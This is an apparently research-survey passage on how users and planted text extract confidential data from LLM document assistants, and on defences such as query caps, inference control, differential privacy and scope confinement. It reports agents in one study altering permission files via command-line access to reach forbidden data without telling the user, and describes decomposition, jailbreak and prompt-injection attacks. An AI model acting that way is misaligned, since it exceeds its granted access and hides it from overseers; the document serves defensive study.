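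An average leak rate across many secrets is of little use to a firm with one memo to protect. If one secret in ten leaks, the firm needs to know whether its memo is that one, and a tester can find out only by asking about the memo many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the probability that an attempt succeeds as unknown and lets it vary between queries when estimating the risk after *N* attempts.

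Attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent identical prompts to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so a hundred attempts revealed little more than one would have. Changing the question gives the attacker a new *p*. A secret that never leaks under one wording may leak under another, so a user who adapts can do better than one who only repeats.

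The effect of adapting questions to the answers varies. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), an automated attacker had up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios against eight models. Of its successes, 64.8% came on the first attempt, and adapting to the target added 8.3 percentage points to the success rate. Fairoze and colleagues' adaptive prompts worked well on Claude Opus 4.6, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro they recovered only 23% of four-digit secrets, compared with 44% for fixed prompts.

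The repetition formula also assumes that each attempt reveals either the secret or nothing, but some attacks collect a little evidence from every answer. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, hid a four-digit PIN in a small open model's instructions and asked the model for lists of random numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN or a near copy, then calculated which PIN made the remaining lists most likely. In a development test with 12 PINs, the attack never recovered the exact PIN from one to three lists, but recovered it half the time from 20. In the final test, it recovered 24 of 50 PINs from about 20 lists each. The attack needs the model's weights, which the manager would have only if the firm used an open model and the manager could run a copy.

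*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a lower bound for such attacks. If each reply carries I bits of information about the target, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

N = log(1/ε) / I

queries. With logarithms to base 2, an error rate of 1% and 0.1 bit per reply, that is 67 queries, and doubling the leak halves the number. In the paper's experiments, showing the model's reasoning or its word probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query and cut the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. An operator can therefore make adaptive querying slower by hiding both.

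### The D-SEC model

A firm could stop every adaptive user by refusing every question, so an analysis of defences also has to consider how much they hinder honest users. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) includes both concerns in its Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model, or D-SEC. In this model, a developer protects an application M with a defence D, an attacker tries to exploit the application, and a legitimate user tries to get work done. The defence may check inputs, check outputs or change the model's own instructions.

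Attackers and users both interact with the application in sessions. A session is a sequence of transactions, each a prompt and the feedback it receives, and the feedback can shape the next prompt. D-SEC draws attacker and user sessions from separate probability distributions, which both depend on the application and the defence. Each session has a length N and an outcome B. For an attacker, B = 1 means every attack failed, and for a user it means the defence blocked at least one legitimate request.

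Security Q is then the share of attacker sessions that fail, which Pfister and colleagues call the attacker failure rate. Utility R is the share of user sessions that finish without a block, the session completion rate. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence that maximises

V(D) = (1 − λ) Q(D) + λ R(D).

Blocking everything is optimal at λ = 0, where only security counts, and blocking nothing is optimal at λ = 1. An analyst can replace Q and R with other measures, such as attacks weighted by severity or the number of prompts a successful attacker needed.

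### Evidence from a public game

Pfister and colleagues, of the security company Lakera, collected their attacks through Gandalf, a web game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. Players start with a model that has no defence, then move to one with a short instruction to keep the password secret. Three defences follow in random order: a filter for certain strings, a second model call that checks the exchange, and a long, detailed instruction. The last level combines all three. The experiment ran in October and early November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players, who were randomly assigned to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks.

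The game records a success only when the player enters the correct password, so the labels do not depend on how a judge interprets the answer. In the general chat version, successful players needed on average four to seven prompts to get past the short instruction and 28 to 35 to get past the long one. The manager's query budget of 200 is well above both ranges.

Restricting the application to a narrow task seemed to help. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels in general chat, 1.12 when the model could talk only about wizards and 1.01 when it could only summarise text. But of the players who reached the last level, 2.9% beat it in general chat, compared with 6.4% in the wizard version and 6.3% in the summarising version. Players had to beat every earlier level to get there, so those who did so in the harder versions may have been more skilled. The benefit of a narrow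 task may also be smaller in a workplace, because a restructuring memo falls within a personnel assistant's subject, whereas the password had nothing to do with wizards.

Layering worked because the defences caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted players' final prompts to the three middle defences, only 14.5% were blocked by all three. To measure how often the defences blocked legitimate requests, they wrote 60 that resembled attacks, such as questions about ciphers. The table compares ways of combining the defences.

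| When to block | Attacks blocked | Borderline requests allowed | V at λ = 0.25 | V at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any defence objects | 87% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| All defences object | 15% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Best rule for the chosen λ | Varies | Varies | 0.81 | 0.85 |

A developer who cares mostly about security should block when any defence flags a problem, while an intermediate rule works better for one who cares mostly about usability. The defences also need to fail in different ways. The second model call was weaker than expected, partly because it used the same model as the application and was open to the same attacks. Counting blocks also misses some of the loss of usability, since GPT-4's median answer was about 15% shorter with the long instruction than with no defence.

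Pfister and colleagues also tested an adaptive defence that ends a session after T blocked prompts. They applied it to successful sessions in which none of the defences had caught the final prompt. With T = 3, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players' earlier prompts had triggered the defences.

For honest users, the cost depends on how long the system keeps counting. If a defence wrongly flags each question with probability *q*, a user who asks L questions avoids a lockout with probability

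Σ C(L, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ᴸ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from 0 to T − 1.

The combined defence wrongly blocked about 2% of ordinary requests with the two better models. At that rate and T = 3, an employee who asks ten questions has about a 0.1% chance of a lockout. The chance rises to 76% over 200 questions with no reset. A daily reset solves the problem for honest staff, but it also lets the manager set off two alarms every day for four weeks without being locked out.

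Gandalf's players had more freedom and better feedback than the manager would, because they chose to attack, faced no penalty and could check each guess against the game. But many were casual players, and a session counts as a failed attack even if the player got bored. The secret was always a single word in the model's prompt, with no access control to keep it out. The three models are old, and Pfister and colleagues caution that they did not put equal effort into each defence. The data are better evidence of how people vary their questions than of how often a current assistant would leak.

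D-SEC's separation of attackers from users is also harder to apply in a workplace. The manager is both, and may ask 30 honest questions about payroll for every one about the closure. An analyst can still measure the two kinds of session separately in a test, but locking the manager out of a live system also stops the honest work.

### Whether staff would go to the trouble

Critics can object that the adaptive model is too pessimistic for staff. Employees are identifiable and under contract, and the firm logs every question they ask, so few would spend weeks looking for wording that works. If the firm assumes a tireless expert, it might spend money on an improbable threat or make the assistant so cautious that nobody uses it.

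The usual reply is that automated assistants have made it easy to keep trying. *PIPETTE* describes attacks in which one model rewrites the attack based on earlier results while another scores how close each attempt came, over hundreds of queries per task. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also uses language models as attackers over several rounds. The manager could describe a refusal to a chatbot at home and ask for twenty other ways to phrase the question, with no special skill and little effort.

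That reply is more convincing about effort than about risk. A chatbot can write the questions, but the manager still has to submit them under their own name, and a script that submitted hundreds overnight would be easy to spot. Automated attacks also don't yet fully match human ones. On a selected set of tests, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in their competition collectively succeeded every time.

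The firm therefore has good reason to assume that even an employee with no technical background will ask well-chosen questions. It should base the number of questions it assumes on the limit it enforces. If the assistant accepts ten questions a day from each login, 200 in four weeks is a sound query budget whoever writes them. Without a cap, an estimate based on a person's patience is likely to be too low.

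## The user who combines permitted answers

A cap on questions slows trial and error, but the team manager might be able to work out which department will close from a few ordinary answers drawn from the payroll totals and the hiring calendar. None of those answers would quote the restructuring memo, and every permission check would pass. Analysts who use the inferential model therefore judge all the answers together, along with what the user already knew.

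### Access control and inference control

This problem is much older than language models. Census offices and hospitals have long wanted databases that report totals without revealing anyone's record. In *Data Security* (1979), Denning and Denning separate access control from inference control, which is meant to stop a questioner from deducing confidential values from a series of permitted summaries. Every summary reveals some information from the database, so they aim to make deduction impractical rather than impossible.

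*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives a test for a breach. The UNKNOWN set holds the data that a user is not permitted to know. The KNOWN set holds what the user knows, from earlier answers or elsewhere, and it can grow with every answer. The database is compromised once the two sets overlap. An operating system can decide whether to allow access to each file separately, but a database that applies this test has to take into account all its earlier answers to the user.

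One example shows why prior knowledge matters. Nine donors give money to political parties, and the database reports only totals for groups, such as an industry or a region. The three sugar companies gave 120,000 dollars and the three north-eastern donors gave 90,000. Two donors belong to both groups, so subtracting one total from the other shows that the remaining sugar company gave 30,000 more than the remaining north-eastern donor. A questioner who already knows that this north-eastern donor gave 60,000 can work out that the sugar company gave 90,000. Someone without that knowledge learns only the difference and needs further totals to find either amount.

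In the manager's case, the KNOWN set starts with one team's size and pay and some office talk. The UNKNOWN set contains the name of the department and the month of closure.

### Trackers

One safeguard is to refuse totals that cover very few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) test this in *The Tracker* on an invented college with 12 staff. The system refuses any query that matches fewer than 2 people or more than 10. The upper limit stops a questioner from asking about everyone except one person and subtracting the result from the total for all staff.

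The questioner wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. A direct query matches one person, so the system refuses it. It does answer these two:

| Query | People matched | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90K |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75K |
| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15K |

The description "women who are not computer science professors" is a tracker. It pads the forbidden query with enough other people to make it acceptable, and the questioner then subtracts them. This tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. If the database has *n* records and refuses queries that match fewer than *k* or more than *n* − *k*, a general tracker is any description T for which

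2*k* ≤ COUNT(T) ≤ *n* − 2*k*.

With 12 staff and *k* = 2, T has to match between 4 and 8 people. The college has seven men, so "male" qualifies. The questioner can then find the total *q*(C) for any group C that is too small to ask about:

*q*(C) = *q*(C or T) + *q*(C or not T) − *q*(everyone).

The first two terms together count members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The system may refuse a query about everyone, but the questioner can get that total by adding the totals for men and women. For Dodd, the total for "men, or female computer science professors" is $119K, the total for "women, or female computer science professors" is $90K, and the total for everyone is $194K. The result is again $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K.

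A stricter size limit does not solve the problem. General trackers are possible until *k* exceeds a quarter of the records, and a pair of descriptions can serve as a tracker until *k* exceeds a third. Denning and colleagues also cite a finding that often more than 99% of possible groups can serve as trackers, so a questioner can find one by guessing. They conclude that severe size limits can ruin a database for honest users without securing it. An organisation has to give up either complete secrecy or exact totals for arbitrary groups.

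Other controls restrict how queries overlap. Dobkin and colleagues consider a database that only gives sums over groups of exactly *k* records and lets no two queries share more than *r* of them. A questioner who knows no record in advance then needs at least 1 + (*k* − 1)/*r* queries to find one. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, the minimum is ten queries, so a limit of nine per person would be safe as long as people did not pool their answers. Denning and Denning consider overlap limits impractical because the system would have to compare each query with all the earlier ones.

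They prefer to make the answers slightly wrong. Adding fresh random noise to each answer works poorly, because a questioner can repeat the query and average the results. A better method computes each answer from a random sample of the matching records and uses the same sample when the query is repeated. In a simulation that kept about 94% of records, ordinary counts were within 1% of the truth, while counts obtained with trackers were wrong by several hundred per cent. Trackers produce such large errors because they subtract one large inexact count from another, and the small difference carries the errors of both.

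### Two payroll totals and one new colleague

The manager can use the payroll files in the same way the questioner used the college database. Suppose each monthly file gives a department's total pay as a yearly rate. The finance department's total is 412,000 in March and 471,000 in April, and the hiring calendar shows that one person joined on 1 April. The manager subtracts and concludes that the new colleague earns 59,000 a year, a figure that appears in no document the manager is allowed to open. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both totals cover several people.

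The conclusion holds only if nothing else changed in April. If someone else in finance received a raise of 4,000, the new colleague earns 55,000. The manager can ask when the firm reviews salaries, another ordinary question, and use the answer to judge how likely the conclusion is.

The user needs more answers to work out which department will close, and can reach only a probable conclusion. Suppose the calendar lists posts for every department until December, except logistics, whose last post is in August. Payroll totals for logistics have also fallen for three months, which suggests that the firm is not replacing people who leave. Automation could explain both facts, but combined with the office talk, they make logistics the most likely department to close. The case would be stronger if the model refused to discuss logistics but answered questions about other departments.

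One objection is that the manager could do all this with the files and a spreadsheet. The fault would then lie in the firm's permissions, and the firm would need to change what it publishes. It could report payroll quarterly, or combine small departments into fixed groups and publish only each group's total. Denning and Denning describe the second option as a partitioned database, in which subtracting one total from another can reveal a group's total but never one person's pay.

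The objection is valid but incomplete, because an assistant reduces the work. It finds the two files and matches them by month, and it may draw the conclusion itself if the manager asks what changed. To find out what the assistant adds, an analyst should compare what the manager can infer with it to what the manager could infer from the files alone.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this problem aggregation inference: the user is entitled to each source but may not be entitled to what the sources reveal together. Common access controls, which are based on a person's role or other attributes, check each access separately, so they cannot express a rule about combinations. The paper describes the problem as unsolved in general. It recommends recording which sources contributed to each result and limiting which ones the system may combine for a given person.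 A ban on using payroll and calendar files in the same answer would stop the assistant from doing the subtraction, but the manager could still ask two separate questions and subtract by hand.

### Inferential and security adversaries

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* applies this way of thinking to language models and distinguishes two adversaries by how an analyst scores them. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection usually work this way. An inferential adversary tries to learn a forbidden fact, and is scored on how much it learns.

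Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

IIL = *p*′ log(*p*′ / *p*).

If the firm has eight departments and the manager at first thinks each is equally likely to close, *p* is 0.125. If the answers raise the manager's belief that logistics will close to 0.8, and logistics is the correct department, the leakage is 0.8 × ln(6.4), or about 1.5.

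The factor *p*′ in front of the logarithm makes the score depend on how sure the user ends up. Rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first scores 0.02 and the second 1.98. The formula can still understate harm when the user starts with a strong suspicion. A manager who was 70% sure from office talk and becomes 90% sure scores only 0.23, yet may now be confident enough to warn the team. A firm that uses this measure should therefore also look at the final belief.

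The paper tests the idea with a decomposition attack, in which a small model questions a larger one. The small model receives a forbidden question and writes three harmless-looking subquestions. It notes what is useful in the replies, writes three more subquestions based on those notes, and then answers the original question. The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had filters on its inputs and outputs. The test used 35 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 64 about hazardous chemistry, all chosen because a filter flagged them as unsafe. The multiple-choice format let the researchers measure the small model's probability for the correct option before and after the attack.

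They compared decomposition with a version of PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies. The table gives the average leakage.

| Attacking model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
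| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. The filters also flagged decomposition less, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, compared with up to 2.07 for PAIR. An attack typically involved six exchanges. The comparison somewhat favours decomposition because it can collect a little information from every reply, whereas PAIR had to get a clear answer to a question that the researchers had picked because the filter flagged it.

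This experiment tested general knowledge that a model learned in training, with no private documents, search step or logins. It is good evidence that a user can combine harmless-looking answers into a forbidden one without triggering a filter, but it gives no estimate of what a manager could infer about a memo.

### Information censorship and its cost

If an attacker's success is measured by what they learn, a defence has to limit how much they learn. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* calls such a limit information censorship. A defence meets it if the expected leakage stays below a bound *b* for every possible set of *k* questions and every prior belief that the analyst thinks an attacker might hold.

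The paper's example of such a defence is deliberately simple. The system returns the model's answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing single question would leak L on average, the bound for one question holds when

*t* = *b* / L,

or *t* = 1 if *b* is larger than L. Suppose L is 1.5, as in the manager's case, and the firm will accept 0.15. The assistant may then answer one question in ten. Blanks are no use to anyone, so honest staff also lose nine tenths of the value of every question to which the firm applies the rule.

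The leakage from *k* questions is at most *kb*, plus a term for dependence between the answers. Even if that term is zero, keeping the total for the manager's 200 questions at 0.15 allows only 0.00075 per question, and at that limit the assistant would answer one question in 2,000. The proof also covers only non-adaptive questioning, so it gives no guarantee if the manager bases questions on earlier answers.

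A better defence could withhold fewer answers unnecessarily, but the paper proves that some useful answers must be lost whenever honest users need information that also supports the forbidden conclusion. For example, a recruiter has to know whether logistics has any posts in the autumn, but the answer is also one of the manager's best clues. The firm must also list the forbidden conclusions in advance and estimate what its staff already believe, which is feasible for one memo but hardly for a whole archive.

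### Later tests with tables and documents

Later experiments come closer to the manager's position. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several model-driven agents one table each. One table might hold customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. No table contained the sensitive fact, such as a named customer's likely heart trouble, but an attacker could piece it together by questioning the agents in turn. When the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases.

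Two defences helped. In the first, agents tried to guess what the questioner was after. They blocked 89–97% of sensitive queries, but legitimate combinations succeeded only 53–62% of the time, down from 65–76%. In the second, agents pooled their records of the questioner's queries, and any agent could veto an answer. They blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries, and legitimate combinations succeeded 66–70% of the time. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each case, whereas the manager would have to discover which files to combine, so the leakage figures approximate an upper limit.

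The benefit of pooled records fits Dobkin and colleagues' point that a decision must take account of earlier answers. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) provides further evidence from tutoring software meant to help students without giving away the solution to an assigned problem. Students could get round this by asking, over several sessions, for worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers. Defences that looked at one session at a time did not reduce this leakage. A ledger of what each student had already received cut it from 0.58 to 0.08 with one tutor and from 1.00 to 0.18 with another, and honest students still completed 98% of their problems. The ledger requires a list of the steps in the solution it protects. A firm would need a similar list of the facts that point to the closure, which is harder to write for a business decision than for a homework problem.

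Research on documents has found related failures. *Doc-PP* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about documents with restricted content. Models could obey a direct ban on revealing a value but disclose it during a broader task, such as summarising the document's methodology. The benchmark's defence sometimes failed when a reader could deduce the restricted value. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that use a company's private files and also search the web. An observer who sees only the web searches can combine them to infer company secrets. Because this observer never sees the agent's answers, they are more like an outside search provider than the manager.

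Evidence also suggests that leakage does not necessarily keep growing. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed cooperating agents over as many as 20 turns and recorded when each protected value first appeared. About 62% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns, with no sustained accumulation afterwards. The study counted protected values that the agents disclosed, so it would miss a conclusion that a reader drew from two payroll totals. Still, an analyst should not estimate the leakage from 200 questions by multiplying the leakage from one question by 200.

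### Differential privacy

Information censorship requires a guess about what the attacker already believes. Differential privacy avoids this by comparing two versions of the data. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set amount. Let M be a system that uses some randomness, and let D and D′ be collections that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

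Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the record makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. If someone tries to tell from the output whether the record is in the collection, their rate of correct detections can exceed their rate of false alarms by at most 5 percentage points. This maximum rises to 46 points at ε = 1 and 99.99 points at ε = 10.

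The system can meet the definition for a total by adding random noise whose average size is the largest amount one person can contribute, divided by ε. If nobody in the firm earns more than 150,000, then at ε = 1 the average error is 150,000. That hides the new colleague's 59,000 very well, but it makes a department total of 412,000 almost useless. Differential privacy works best for statistics about large groups, since the same error would hardly matter in a payroll of 300 million.

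The guarantee also covers repeated questions. If a system answers T questions with losses ε₁ to ε_T, the whole series has a loss of at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T,

and the δ values add up in the same way. Unlike the bound for information censorship, this basic composition rule also holds for adaptive querying. One hundred questions at 0.1 each add up to 10. At that level an output may be about 22,000 times likelier with a record than without it, so an answer-by-answer guarantee that looks strong can permit almost certain detection by the end.

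*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024) explains a tighter rule, advanced composition, under which the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. In this example, the rule gives about 6.3 instead of 10 if the analyst accepts an extra one-in-a-million chance of failure. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of five differentially private RAG systems, shows that the rule gives no improvement once the loss per answer reaches about 0.69. Three of the five systems operate mainly around ε = 10. The reported ε covers a single answer for some systems and all answers for others, so a reader needs to know what each value covers before comparing them.

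Actual attacks have been much less successful than these limits allow. In two of the systems at ε = 10, membership-inference attacks scored 0.45–0.53, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, compared with 0.61–0.66 without protection. Zhang treats these results as evidence about those systems on those documents. The guarantee itself would permit a score as high as 0.99995.

### Why it suits documents badly

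A document assistant has to return particular facts, and often the documents themselves. Suppose the assistant shows its sources, and consider the chance that it displays the restructuring memo. If the memo were not in the collection, that chance would be zero. The definition then gives

Pr[memo shown] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ.

A differentially private retriever that returns whole documents can return any given document with probability at most δ, however large ε is. At a typical δ of 0.0001, the head of personnel, who is entitled to the memo, would see it in at most one of every 10,000 searches on average.

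Adding random noise to the ranking does not solve this problem. Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding noise to each document's relevance score and passing the highest-scoring documents to the model. They say this makes the retriever differentially private, and that the answers are therefore protected too. But the retriever still outputs real documents and has zero chance of returning one that does not exist, so Zhang's argument applies and the claim fails for any useful δ.

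Systems that keep the documents hidden and protect only the answers can satisfy the definition. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* splits the retrieved documents into random groups and runs the model on each group to get a next word. The system counts how many groups produced each word, adds a little noise to the counts, and releases the word with the highest total. This works when many documents support the same answer. If only the memo names logistics, only one group produces that word and it loses to the word the other groups produce, so the method also hides the fact from people who are allowed to know it.

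*Private-RAG* (2025) sets one total budget for a series of questions and uses a filter that stops further use once the budget is exhausted. According to Zhang, each document has its own budget and drops out of use once questions have exhausted it. In the main experimental setting, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of still being in use after about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of them is more likely than not to have dropped out after three.

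Another approach uses the whole privacy budget once, to create a synthetic version of the collection. Users can then ask as many questions as they like without further privacy loss. However, any detail that the synthetic version fails to preserve is lost to every user, and the exact month of a closure could be one such detail.

The firm wants to protect a fact, but these systems protect each document separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a fact that appears in many documents. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records in a system that protects each record at ε = 10. The general bound for the patient is 20 × 10 = 200, which is no protection in practice. With the voting method, a closure mentioned in the memo, a budget draft and a dozen emails could win the vote and appear in the answer, even though the system protected each document as promised.

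If access control keeps the memo out of every answer the manager receives, those answers are the same whether or not the memo is in the collection. This means ε is zero with respect to the memo, which is the strongest possible guarantee, but the manager can still infer the closure from the payroll totals and the calendar. To prevent that, the firm would have to treat every document that reflects the closure as a single record, and the assistant would have to give recruiters less precise answers about which departments are hiring.

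## Assuming the model discloses everything it can read

If a language model never receives a restructuring memo, a team manager can't extract the memo by questioning the model. Some security engineers therefore assume that the user controls the model completely and that it will disclose everything it can read. They rely on software that checks the user's permissions before the model can read a document, rather than on estimates of how well the model resists persuasion.

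Let X be the memo, V the documents that the manager may open, K what the manager already knew, and Y all the answers the manager receives. If nothing but V can reach the model, then

I(X; Y | V, K) = 0.

The answers then reveal nothing about the memo beyond what the manager could have worked out from the permitted files and prior knowledge. This holds for any number of questions, in any wording or language. The formula requires the firm to block every other way the memo's contents could reach the model, including cached answers that drew on the memo.

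The drawback of this assumption is that it rules out designs that rely on the model to withhold what it reads. Suppose the firm stored only individual salaries and the manager needed a department's total. A model that reliably withheld individual salaries could read them and report only the sum. An engineer who assumes full disclosure must instead write a separate program to add up the salaries and show the model only the total.

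### The confused deputy

The reasoning predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

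The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held authority from both the user and the company, and it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have needed a capability for the billing file to direct output to it.

A document assistant can become a confused deputy if it searches with a service account that can open every file. It can then read a confidential memo even when answering a manager who isn't allowed to see it. If the model also chooses which collection to search, a persuasive question may be enough to get the memo.

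Baig and colleagues call a model in this position a stochastic deputy. It has more authority than the request requires, it may respond differently to the same input, and it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A programmer could modify Hardy's compiler to keep its two authorities separate, but they argue that a language model cannot do this reliably. They also argue that testing cannot certify that a model will keep them separate, because passing any number of trials only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

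*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The post recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model, and repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

### A guarantee that ignores the model

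The adversary in Baig and colleagues' threat model has a valid login with limited permissions, can forge or replay requests, and sees everything the server returns to the model. The adversary also controls the text in the model's context, and thereby decides which tools the model calls and with what values.

Baig and colleagues studied a hotel-management service in which each tenant is a hotel. A conventional booking tool takes a hotel's identifier, checks that the user may see that hotel, and returns its bookings. The model supplies the identifier, so if the user manages three hotels and is working on one, text planted in a guest's note could cause the model to fetch bookings from another. The check would pass because the user may see both hotels.

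Their design removes the hotel identifier from the tool. Instead, the server reads the user's permitted hotels from a cryptographically signed credential and restricts every database query to those hotels. Scope confinement is the guarantee that a session returns only data the user is entitled to. It holds here because the permitted hotels come only from the signed credential, so nothing the model writes can change them, and every query returns only rows that belong to those hotels. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the model behaves.

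The restriction has to cover linked records too. In the hotel data, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another hotel. This happened in 15.72% of rows in the worst-affected relationship, and all the cross-hotel records that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Document collections organised as graphs have the same problem. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorisation at each step between items. With this defence, if an entry in the hiring calendar linked to the memo, the manager's permission to read the calendar would not be enough for the search to follow the link.

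The guarantee rests on four assumptions, and ordinary engineering can break each of them:

- All data must pass through the checks. The production system enforces the restriction in application code, so any code that opens its own database connection can read every hotel's data. A stronger version has the database itself refuse such access, but Baig and colleagues tested that only on a local copy.
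- The recorded permissions must match what the organisation intended. The server can verify that a credential is genuine, but not that an administrator was right to grant it.
- Nothing may change the permitted set during a connection. The production database, MySQL, cannot enforce this.
- One user's connection must never serve another user. Opening a new connection for each request took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although the test ran over a slow network path. An engineer who reused connections to save time could expose one user's data to the next without causing any error.

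Baig and colleagues also ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one set, the user was entitled to data from three hotels, was working on one, and made a plausible business request for figures from another. When the tool accepted a hotel identifier, the models tried to fetch the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. When the tool did not accept an identifier, it did not supply another hotel's data in any of 56 trials.

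In 12 of those 56 trials, however, the agent got the data another way. The test system kept the permitted set in an ordinary file, and these agents used their command-line access to alter the file or write a new one. None of them told the user. The production system uses signed credentials instead, and it rejected the altered credentials the researchers sent. A firm that gives its assistant a command line therefore has to protect both the search tool and everything the assistant can reach through the command line.

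All 26 disclosures involved hotels that the user was entitled to see, so none violated scope confinement as Baig and colleagues define it. They do show models going beyond the task, which matters most when the person logged in has broad permissions and someone else has planted text. In the invented firm, the head of personnel is most at risk, because that person's assistant can read the memo and might also read an instruction hidden in the hiring calendar. A manager who tricks an assistant limited to the manager's own files gets only information already in those files.

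Developers can't assume that their software includes such checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build model-driven agents. By default, all three control which tools a model can call, but none checks whether the user is authorised to use the particular values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a gate that checks every call against a policy written by the operator. No part of the policy may come from a model, because text that corrupts the model could then corrupt the policy too.

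The gate blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts, although an earlier version had accepted "not a number" as a sum of money. It controls actions such as payments but does not restrict the text a user receives, so it cannot stop the model from quoting a memo that is already in the prompt.

### Everyone who will read the answer

When someone other than the person asking will read the answer, the system needs to check both people's permissions. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an email assistant that can search Alice's mailbox and files. Bob can email Alice but cannot read her documents. He sends a message asking her to suggest a day for a meeting, and hides in it an instruction for the assistant to look up a project's revenue and choose a date that matches it.

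When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the revenue figure, 7 million dollars, and encodes it in the reply by proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the date and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob. Every permission check passed because Alice is allowed to read the file. To block the reply, a filter on the draft would have to detect that the date encodes a financial figure and check that figure against Bob's permissions.

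Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control, under which the assistant may use a document only if everyone in the exchange can open it. If Bob copies in Charlie, the system also checks Charlie's permissions. For a shared document, it checks the permissions of everyone who can read it. If any of these people can't open a file, an assistant that lets Alice review drafts must get her explicit consent before using it. An assistant that sends email automatically must leave the file out.

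Consent helps only if the assistant asks the right question. Alice has already approved a draft that looked harmless, but she would be more likely to notice the problem if the assistant asked whether it could use the revenue file in a message to Bob.

The rule also matters inside the firm, even if nobody is attacking the assistant. The head of personnel might ask for a draft reply to the manager's question about autumn posts. An assistant that checks only the head's permissions could draw on the memo and write that logistics will not be hiring. An assistant that follows the participant-aware rule would use only the payroll totals and the calendar. The rule makes the assistant less helpful, especially for email to outsiders, who can open almost none of the firm's files.

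### Documents inside the model

Checking permissions before retrieval works because the documents stay outside the model. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on an organisation's own material, removes that separation. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which do not record which document contributed what or who could open it. If the firm fine-tuned its assistant on the memo, the model could reveal the closure to the manager without searching for anything. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a paraphrase can reveal a confidential plan just as well as the exact text.

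Under this assumption, the permission check applies to the model as a whole. A user may use a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training set. A graph can represent the choice of users and training documents, with documents on one side, users on the other, and a line wherever a user may open a document. A safe combination is a biclique, a group of users and a group of documents in which every user has a line to every document.

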